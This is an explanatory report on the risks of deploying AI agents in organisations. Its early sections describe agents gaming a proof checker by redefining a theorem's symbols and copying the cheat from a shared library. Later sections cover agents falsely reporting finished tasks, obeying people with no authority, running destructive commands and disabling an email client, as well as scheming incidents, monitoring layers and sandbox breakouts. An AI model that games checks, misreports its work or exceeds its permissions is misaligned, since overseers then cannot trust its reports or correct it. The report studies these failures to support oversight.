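Vaid put a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. Cheating fell sharply when the cheat in the record had no label, but most agents still cheated when it was marked as accepted by the check. With an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A similar note placed in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

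Agents carried the habit over to new work but passed little of it on to new agents. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a fresh problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the old agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. An institution might therefore limit the spread by starting a new agent for each batch of work. This fits a study cited by Anderson, in which researchers found that ideas spreading from agent to agent are currently easy to contain.

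Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every problem was impossible to pass honestly, which gave the agents a strong temptation to cheat, whereas most complaints to a clothing shop have an honest solution. The experiments show how a cheat spreads once it exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how often one would arise in an office.

### From 2% to 42%

The two rates from the networks show how badly an individual rate can understate a group's. Suppose that an agent cheats 2% of the time if none of its six neighbours cheated in the previous round, and 44% of the time if at least one did. If a share c of the agents cheated in one round, and the cheats are scattered at random, then

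share cheating in the next round = 0.02 + 0.42 × [1 − (1 − c)⁶]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of an agent's six neighbours cheated, and 0.42 is how much that adds to the agent's own chance of cheating. The share of agents that cheat rises from 2% to 7%, 16%, 30%, 39% and then 42%, where it levels off. An evaluator who knew only the 2% would expect 20 cheats per round among 1,000 agents, but after five rounds there would be about 420 per round. If the share started at the 7% that Vaid measured for agents working alone, it would reach the same level one round sooner.

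The calculation is rough because cheating agents cluster in real networks, and because the 44% averages over agents with one cheating neighbour and agents with several. The rates can also fall to zero when the task changes, as they did on the second problem.

Connecting agents also makes groups differ more. Suppose ten agents share a record, each has a 2% chance of starting to cheat, and 94% of them copy an accepted cheat. In 82% of such teams, nobody cheats in the first round. In the other 18%, at least one agent does, and almost all of them cheat in the second round. The average in the second round is about 17%, but hardly any team is near it. A shop that tried three teams for one round would have a 55% chance of seeing no cheating.

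### A hundred agents and 71 problems

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes how cheating arose and spread among AI agents without researchers planting it. Clark (2026) summarises the paper at length in *Import AI 472*. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems ranging from exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents had a message board, private messages and a shared library that stored every accepted proof. The researchers instructed them not to cheat and warned that cheating would earn zero credit.

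According to the technology site tbreak, the automatic check looked for banned words, changes outside the part that agents could edit, and errors when the proof ran. It didn't check whether the theorem's meaning had changed. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that an agent could redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unproven statement trivially true without changing its text.

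The agents started at 11:18 and had solved 37 problems honestly by 12:15, when one of them found this loophole. The check accepted its fake proofs, and the library stored them automatically. Other agents searched the library for good techniques and worked out the trick. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Nine agents used the exploit without hesitation. Another five held back at first, then joined in. Some of those five concluded that the threat of zero credit was a bluff, since the cheats kept passing. Each solved problem also disappeared from the pool, so honest agents kept losing unfinished work to faster cheaters. Another 24 agents refused to cheat and tried to stop the cheating, and the other 62 never noticed it.

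Of the 38 agents that noticed, 24 objected and 14 cheated. That is a much better record than Luna's in Vaid's teams, although the model, the task and the chance to communicate all differed. Without being told to, the objectors warned their peers in private and in public, filed bug reports and proposed better checks, and one announced a boycott. A test of one agent working alone would have missed both this useful behaviour and the spread of the cheat. One objector guessed that the exercise was an alignment test, so some of the good conduct may be due to evaluation awareness.

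The warnings failed because the objectors could not act on them. No one was monitoring the reporting channel while the agents worked, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove a fake from the library or penalise a cheater. tbreak quotes the researchers as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". Vaid's experiments suggest that timing mattered too, because the check had accepted the fake proofs before anyone could object, and a warning has far less effect after that. Letting agents delete entries might have helped, but cheaters could then have deleted honest proofs too.

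The study has no comparison group, so it can't measure how much the library added to what the agents would have done separately. But the agents' own files show that they copied the method from the library. tbreak reports that the split between cheaters, converts and objectors recurred in independent runs.

### Drawing the group in advance

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) offers a method for analysing a group of agents without running them. An analyst first draws a diagram of the group, with separate symbols for software that always behaves the same way, AI agents whose behaviour varies, and people. Lines show who informs whom, who gives tasks to whom, and which parts affect each other only through something they share. A second diagram puts the steps in chronological order, with dashed arrows wherever a later step changes an earlier one.

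The analyst then looks for loops. Darius and colleagues, following a classification by the researcher Jochen Fromm, expect a loop to settle if some of its influences reinforce a behaviour and others restrain it, and to run out of control if they all push the same way.

Their longest example is a welfare system in which both authorities and citizens use agents. A citizen's agent applies for a benefit, and an authority's agent estimates the risk of fraud. The law may forbid the authority's agent to use ethnicity, but the postcode can act as a stand-in. The tax office and the employment service then receive the label "high risk" without the data behind it. Their agents rely on similar data and reach similar conclusions, so each seems to confirm the others.

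Investigators then use the labels to decide where to check. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong in each of two districts, and investigators check 200 claims in one and 40 in the other. They will find about 10 wrong claims in the first district and 2 in the second. An agent that counts cases will rate the first as five times as risky, and the next round of checks will follow that rating. People in the first district may stop applying, and the authorities' agents may take the drop to mean that fewer people need help. In the final stages of the example, citizens lose trust in the system and some withdraw from it.

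Darius and colleagues draw partly on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. They present their system of interacting agents as a scenario and don't claim that it will come about. In it, citizens' agents also discover loopholes in the procedures, and knowledge of these spreads quickly through connected groups until the authorities close them. Something similar happened in the DeepMind experiment more than eight months later.

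The diagrams could have revealed the two structural weaknesses of that experiment. They would have shown a loop from the agents to the check, then to the library, and back to the agents. They would also have shown that agents had no way to correct the library and that their reporting channel led to nobody. An analyst could reasonably have concluded that one accepted fake would reach every agent and that objections would not stop it. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the study's list of 17 risks is so broad that some entry would fit almost any failure.

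The method could not have predicted how many agents would cheat. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of the interactions does not determine the effect. In Vaid's results, for example, the same diagram fits both the teams of Luna agents, nearly all of which copied an accepted cheat, and the Claude Opus 5.5 agents, none of which did. The diagram also does not show that one sentence about acceptance can produce the first cheats, or that a quarter of the agents will object. The scenarios have no probabilities or dates, so nobody can score them as forecasts.

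The diagrams would probably have misled analysts about the effect of rejecting cheats. Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but a third of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated, because rejected cheats stayed there for others to read. An analyst would have drawn a strict reviewer as a restraining influence and expected the loop to settle. A more careful diagram would have needed separate lines for the verdict and the code, and it is hard to see why anyone would have drawn them before seeing the result.

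The drawing is still an easy way to decide which groups to test. If the shop finds that its refund agents all read one file of past decisions, it can plant a wrongly approved refund in a copy of that file and count how many agents repeat the mistake. It can then run the test again with the decision marked as reversed, and again with the entry deleted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, but leaves open whether deleting a cheat from the shared record after it is rejected would stop it from spreading.

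## Approving a general-purpose agent for use in an organisation

The clothing shop could plan its tests because it knew what its agents were for. Suppose it now considers a general-purpose agent for its office, with access to a mailbox, the shared drive, a web browser and a company card. Staff would ask it to do whatever came up that day, such as finding a cheaper courier, sorting out a double booking or chasing a late invoice. The operations manager has to sign a risk assessment before anyone can use it.

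In an ordinary risk assessment, the manager lists each thing the system will do, rates how likely it is to go wrong and how bad that would be, and decides what to do about the worst entries. The refund agent's list needed perhaps six entries, because the agent could pay the wrong sum, refuse a valid claim, show one customer another's address, and do little else wrong. For the office agent, the manager can list "chasing invoices" and "booking couriers", but nobody knows what else staff will ask it to do later.

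*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that many agents never get past the experimental phase because assessors won't authorise behaviour they can neither characterise nor guarantee. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for Australia's government after consulting insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups. Conventional risk management requires organisations to assess each new activity before deployment and write down its full scope. Nobody can write down everything a general-purpose agent might do, and the agent may handle the same request differently on different days.

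Listing more activities helps less than one might expect, because the danger is often in the combination. An agent with twelve tools can combine them in 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. Opening the payroll file and emailing a supplier are both ordinary, but an agent that does both in one job can send the supplier everyone's salary. Anything missing from the list also counts as harmless, so a more careful assessment can make the same agent look more dangerous. For example, one assessor might list ten activities with an expected loss of £2,000 a year, while a more careful colleague lists 25 with an expected loss of £5,000.

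Organisations usually handle this by limiting the agent to what the list covers. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found two common patterns: internal assistants whose output a person or a program can check, such as coding tools, and customer-facing agents that follow a strict procedure. They think narrow agents of this kind can be very valuable where an organisation makes many similar decisions. But the shop wanted the office agent for odd jobs, which it would have to give up under this approach.

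Refusing to approve an agent has a downside too. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can approve open-ended agents for themselves, without a risk department. A buyer at the shop who has one at home may well start forwarding it work emails, exposing the shop to risks it hasn't assessed.

### Approving plans instead of the agent

Reid and colleagues raise two other possibilities and leave open which would work. One is to have the agent submit its plans for approval. If the office agent is asked to find a cheaper courier, it might propose to collect last quarter's delivery invoices, request quotes from four firms and draft a comparison. The manager can assess this plan because a plan for one job has a limited number of steps, and the shop can block any other steps.

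Someone has to read the agent's plans. If it submits 60 a day and each takes four minutes to read properly, the reviewer spends four hours on them. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests wear down a reviewer's attention until approving becomes a reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's load, letting automatic rules approve low-risk steps that staff can reverse, and planting known bad plans in the queue. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted plans, the organisation can roughly estimate that 40% of real bad plans get through. The automatic rules need a list of safe steps, such as "read a public web page", but this is much shorter than a list of everything staff might want the agent to do.

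An agent's plan is a prediction of what it will do, and it can be wrong. Agents revise their plans as they see the results of their actions. Suppose a shop approves an agent's plan to get quotes from four couriers, but one of them gives quotes only by telephone. The agent has to stop or improvise, and the shop must decide how big a change needs fresh approval. A model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what it goes on to do, so the shop would also need software that compares each action with the approved steps.

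The other possibility is to treat the agent like an apprentice, starting it on a few supervised jobs and giving it more as evidence of its fitness builds up. The organisation then doesn't have to settle everything in advance, but gathering the evidence is slow. Two hundred supervised jobs without a serious error are still compatible with an error rate of about 1.5%, and they are weak evidence about kinds of job the agent hasn't yet done.

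Reid and colleagues object that nobody can punish an AI or make it answer for its actions, so it would not be accountable in the way an apprentice is. An apprentice who could lose the job has a reason to be careful between inspections. Because the AI cannot be held accountable, the manager who spent four minutes reviewing a plan also carries all the blame when it goes badly.

Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or body to answer for each agent, as managers answer for their teams. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already takes this approach with the firms it regulates. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether they built the AI system or bought it, and must show that they understand its autonomy, its risks and the controls it needs. This settles who answers to the regulator,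 but it doesn't make the agent more careful, and a manager who must answer for behaviour that nobody could foresee has a good reason not to approve it.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, raises the same problem for a whole market. It can apply to a British shop that uses an AI system to hire staff in Dublin, because it covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

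The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as hiring, education or credit scoring. The list doesn't include handling refunds, which the refund agent does, or everyday office work, for which the supplier sells the office agent. But if a manager asks the office agent to rank 80 applicants for a warehouse job, it is doing high-risk work, even though the software hasn't changed.

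In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act rests on assumptions that fit conventional systems better than agents. These assumptions are that regulators can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides cleanly between people in defined roles. But an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings that its users give it.

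Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude lost money in the first month, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. With better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the system did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Although its purpose was the same in both offices, approving it for the *Journal* based on its results at Anthropic would have been a serious mistake.

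They find other ways in which the Act fits agents poorly. Providers of high-risk systems must declare their systems' accuracy, but an agent that allocates scarce housing has to weigh efficiency against fairness and local policy, and often no single decision is correct. The Act divides duties among the maker of the model, the provider of the system and the organisation that deploys it. A company that only makes a tool the agent uses, such as a calendar connector, has none of these roles. Regulators get much of their information before a system goes on sale, but an agent's risks often appear only in use.

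Defenders of the Act can answer several of these points. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents, though it calls the Commission's thinking preliminary. A model's autonomy and tool use can count towards classing it as a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its maker. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves note that the voluntary code of practice for such makers asks for open-ended tests of models working with tools, and for monitoring after release. Providers of agents also have obligations under other laws, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability among them.

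The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 also tighten the idea of intended purpose. Under them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Providers would therefore no longer be able to avoid the obligations for high-risk systems by being vague about what their agents are for.

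If the shop changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, the shop legally becomes its provider. The original provider must then share documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the system should not be adapted for high-risk use. Suppliers thus have two reasons to state in writing that the agent is not for hiring, and the shop alone would then be responsible for its use on the 80 applications. It is useful for the manager to know who is responsible, but the manager still can't predict what colleagues will ask the agent to do. The practical step is probably to block the agent from the folder where applications arrive.

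The defenders' case is weaker on enforcement. Authorities can examine a system that its provider has classed as not high-risk, and can have it withdrawn from the market. But Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units. It paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR had 30 people working solely on the risks of agents.

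California and New York instead base the heavier duties on who developed the model, not on what it is for. This avoids guessing an agent's uses, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it can miss capable agents from smaller companies.

### Duties in force in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules. The dates below come from National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission's *AI Act* and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

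| Applies from | Duty | Effect on the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Rules out these uses whatever the agent's purpose |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models | Fall on the company that made the model |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI; providers must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way | Matters once the agent writes to customers |
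| December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking extends to systems sold before August | Falls mainly on the supplier |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | Would cover the 80 applications |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Unlikely to matter |

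If the agent ranks the applicants in December 2026, the high-risk duties don't yet apply, though the shop still has to obey other laws. Nobody can yet use experience to test the argument that these duties fit agents badly. The delay also gives the Commission time to finish its guidelines.

The transparency duties do apply, and they show how regulators assign responsibility. The Commission's final guidelines on these duties define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that this doesn't necessarily require technical control, so renting the agent would not by itself stop the shop from being a deployer. The firm also notes that disclosure is limited, because a label doesn't show whether an email is true or who will put any mistake right.

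### A live trial of six agents

An organisation can find out what could go wrong with agents by giving them to a group of people in a closed setting and observing what happens. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, in which twenty AI researchers dealt with six agents for two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and a memory that persisted between conversations. It shared a chat server with its owner and sometimes with other agents and people. Each agent could run any command on its machine, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own operating instructions.

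All six agents ran in the open-source framework OpenClaw, four on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira and colleagues encouraged the participants to break the agents, reasoning that agents in public use will inevitably meet people who try to break them.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Some fell into loops that consumed computing resources, and some mistook an impostor for their owner. Agents also passed unsafe practices to one another. Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures to combining a language model with tools, lasting memory, delegated authority and several people talking to it at once.

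In one case, during a dispute about keeping some information confidential, an agent disabled its entire email client because it had no tool for deleting emails. It did not reliably check whether the information was gone. A careful assessor might have listed leaking a secret and losing the mailbox as separate risks. Hardly anyone would have listed this sequence, because risk assessments list what an agent can do, and this sequence began with a missing capability.

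In several cases agents also reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not. This is a problem for the ideas discussed above, because a manager who approves plans, or who extends an apprentice's duties based on its record, needs to know what the agent did, and the agent's own account is the easiest source to use. The trial suggests that the shop should check the mailbox and the bank statement instead.

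Shapira and colleagues argue that this kind of trial suits the search for "unknown unknowns", since a single concrete example is often enough to prove that a weakness exists. It cannot measure how common the weakness is. Twenty experts trying to cause trouble for two weeks do not represent normal office use, and the agents had wider permissions than a careful organisation would grant. Software faults also often stopped scheduled tasks from starting, and people had to step in. Both models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so an institution should reuse the method but not rely on the results.

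Shapira and colleagues also report five further cases from the trial in which agents resisted improper requests, for example by refusing to help fake the sender of an email or by coordinating with one another over a suspicious request. The agents were less independent than the researchers had expected. They very rarely used the features that let them work alone, and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Occasionally one solved a hard problem, such as setting up an email service over several hours of trial and error. A shop that expects an office agent to save time would want to know early that staff may spend some of that time answering its questions.

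The shop could run a modest version with a copied mailbox full of invented letters. It would need a few employees to give the agent ordinary work, and at least one person with no authority over the agent to make requests of it.

### Incidents after approval

People keep finding failures for as long as they use an agent. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for such failures in 183,420 transcripts of chatbot conversations and command-line sessions that people had shared on X, formerly Twitter. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that were related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its users or developers don't share. Laboratory tests can provoke such behaviour but don't show that it happens in ordinary use.

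That is about one incident in 263 transcripts, but it is not a failure rate. People share striking transcripts, so the collection leaves out routine successes, such as an agent booking a courier correctly. It also leaves out incidents that users never noticed and those inside companies that forbid sharing.

The trend is more informative than the total. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, but that could be because the subject had become fashionable and more people were posting about it, so the increase has to be compared with the growth in public discussion. If discussion had doubled over the same months, incidents would still have risen about 2.5-fold relative to discussion. Wider use of agents could explain some of that remaining increase, but a regulator would still care about it, because the harm depends on the number of incidents, whatever the rate per user.

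A count of incidents doesn't show how serious they were. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both were present in 25 cases. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

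Reid and colleagues think the failures most useful to know about are the least visible. Public databases mostly record harms that have already become news, and companies worried about their reputation seldom report the small, odd failures they catch in time. The shop can at least record its own small failures. When the spending cap blocks a payment, the shop loses no money, but the blocked payment may be the only warning that the agent has started to buy things nobody asked for.

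### Safety cases and staged release

In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case divides that conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The method suits an agent whose activities nobody can list, because some claims, such as that its unapproved payments are limited, hold whatever the agent does.

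OpenAI wants arguments of this kind for its own models. One of the outside assessments it agreed to in November 2026 gives an idea of their shape. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and thezvi quotes the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not reward such subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
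- If a model did reason about subversion, people could detect that reasoning.

These claims depend on one another. If the reasoning is not detectable, then the absence of known attempts during internal use proves much less.

Most safety cases also rely on several layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. Suppose the office agent tries something harmful in one job in 1,000, a monitor misses one such attempt in ten, and the permission settings let through one in 20. If these failures are independent, harm gets through once in 200,000 jobs. But an unusual request that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the harmful attempts, harm gets through once in 40,000 jobs. It is only safe to multiply the layers' failure rates when somebody has tested the layers together.

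*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the company's current rules, which combine such layers with staged release. A model begins in research, where it works in sealed environments and frontier training has no live internet access. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of these environments to test whether the barriers hold. Employees then use the model for practical work, and OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that involves tools. Customers get access last. The model must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring at first, and more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the product as access widens. It tightened the rules after its test agents' break-in in July, which showed that it could not rely on sandboxing alone.

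Staged release replaces one large prediction with several smaller ones, each informed by the stage before. Forecasts such as OpenAI's simulated deployment of GPT-5.4 can add evidence before the final stage. But employees of an AI company are not typical customers, so success at one stage only partly predicts success at the next.

The reviews have already stopped one release. In late September OpenAI abandoned its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. These are the two faults that would worry the shop most in an office agent.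 Because the model wasn't released, nobody can observe how much harm it would have done or what benefits its users have missed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can draw on long experience of how wings fail, but a safety case for a new model has to include an argument that the testers have thought of the right failures, and that argument has the same weakness as the manager's list. thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough, but thinks that carrying it out in full would put the industry far ahead of where it is now.

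The people who write a safety case also have an interest in its conclusion. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outside assessors should provide a further check, though with less access than Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo may speak to, and that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges the narrower scope. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

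Time is another limit. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers who investigated the July incident had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Even a good safety case from the developer covers only the model, but the manager has to approve a model connected to the shop's own mailbox and bank card. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model makers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with particular tools in a particular place. The manager will have to write a short safety case for the shop, and could also release the agent in stages. In the first month it might read and draft emails but send none. In the second it could write to colleagues, and in the third it could spend up to £100 at a time. Each step would depend on what staff had found in the records of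 the agent's actions, not on the agent's own reports.

This schedule takes three months, and OpenAI was ready to replace GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it. If the supplier changes the model partway through, the shop can start again, pay to keep the old version for as long as the supplier offers it, or decide how much of the evidence still applies.

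## How expert forecasts about AI have turned out

A manager who releases an office agent in stages over three months has to guess how soon the supplier will replace the model. Researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders publish forecasts of how fast AI will improve, and enough of the target dates have now passed to check their accuracy.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

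In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. In March 2025, he had argued that there was a significant chance that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive by 2030.

Todd looked at his own forecasts and those of four groups. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

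Todd made his formal forecasts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the panel surveys the same people repeatedly. This avoids a problem with separate surveys, which can seem to show a change of opinion when only the respondents have changed.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
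|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
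| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First AI solution to an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd's forecast of 32% was higher than most people's, and he had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. He was as surprised as anyone about the Millennium Prize problems, having put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

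Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks this was right. His one forecast that may prove too high is $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026.

Todd is scoring his own forecasts alongside other people's. He chose which forecasts to include, and some of his own are statements he never meant as formal forecasts. The date of the scoring also favours his conclusion. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts about rising quantities for the end of December, and five turn out too low and five too high. By October, the quantities may already have passed three of the low forecasts, but nobody can yet show that any of the high ones is wrong. Scoring in October would then find three errors, all of them "too slow". This can't explain the FrontierMath result, where the score was almost three times the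 forecast with three months to go, and it doesn't apply to the question about work tasks, which had reached its date. But it is a reason to score the whole set again in January.

The forecasts also aren't independent. The same surge in AI development raised benchmark scores, the length of tasks and revenue, so the six underestimates are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they would be if the subjects were unrelated.

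### Why most forecasts were too low

AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecast halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. This was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued, so everyone who hedged this way underestimated AI progress.

He also misread the curve as linear. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another year and a half, while doubling every six months gives 32%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but it describes the early part of the curve much better. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, but not everyone had. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks that already looked clearly too conservative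 in early March.

Superforecasters may have had a further disadvantage, because expecting little change works well in many subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 also did no better than assuming no change. The median of all the participants' forecasts in the tournament was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the extended trend.

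Forecasters who expected little change in AI did poorly. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results AI then achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while domain experts had given 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Forecasters therefore don't underestimate progress in every technology, and a manager who adjusted every expert forecast to assume faster progress would do badly outside AI.

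Accuracy on short-term questions was also almost unrelated to participants' views on long-term risks, so a good record of predicting benchmarks a year ahead is little help in deciding whose warnings about 2100 to believe. A forecaster can be much better at short-term questions than long-term ones. The researcher Ajeya Cotra came third among 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025, but her influential 2020 report centred the arrival of artificial general intelligence on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this was about twenty years too late, although most of the report's assumptions held up.

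### Forecasters who were not too slow

Todd's claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI progress doesn't fit the survey in which Cotra came third. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media, to forecast AI progress by the end of the year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Todd's forecast for a year later was lower than theirs. Most participants were fairly new to working in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This suggests that the tendency to underestimate AI progress is limited to particular groups.

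These forecasters were less accurate about outcomes other than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from for these outcomes.

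A few forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI going from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It had that company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's count Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

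Other scorers judge company leaders more harshly than Todd does. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and by September only one of the five settled ones had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The scorers disagree partly about how to grade predictions that come true late. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, a few months later than Amodei predicted. The ledger counts a miss like that as a failure, while Todd counts it as slight optimism. The ledger also includes few cautious predictions, because these rarely become prominent.

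In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam accepts that AI has done well on benchmarks but disputes what forecasters infer from them. Data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it completing much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's benchmark results would predict, and at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026. Benchmark scores can rise faster than forecast and still overstate how well AI does real work, as they did when Epoch AI tested AI on its own tasks.

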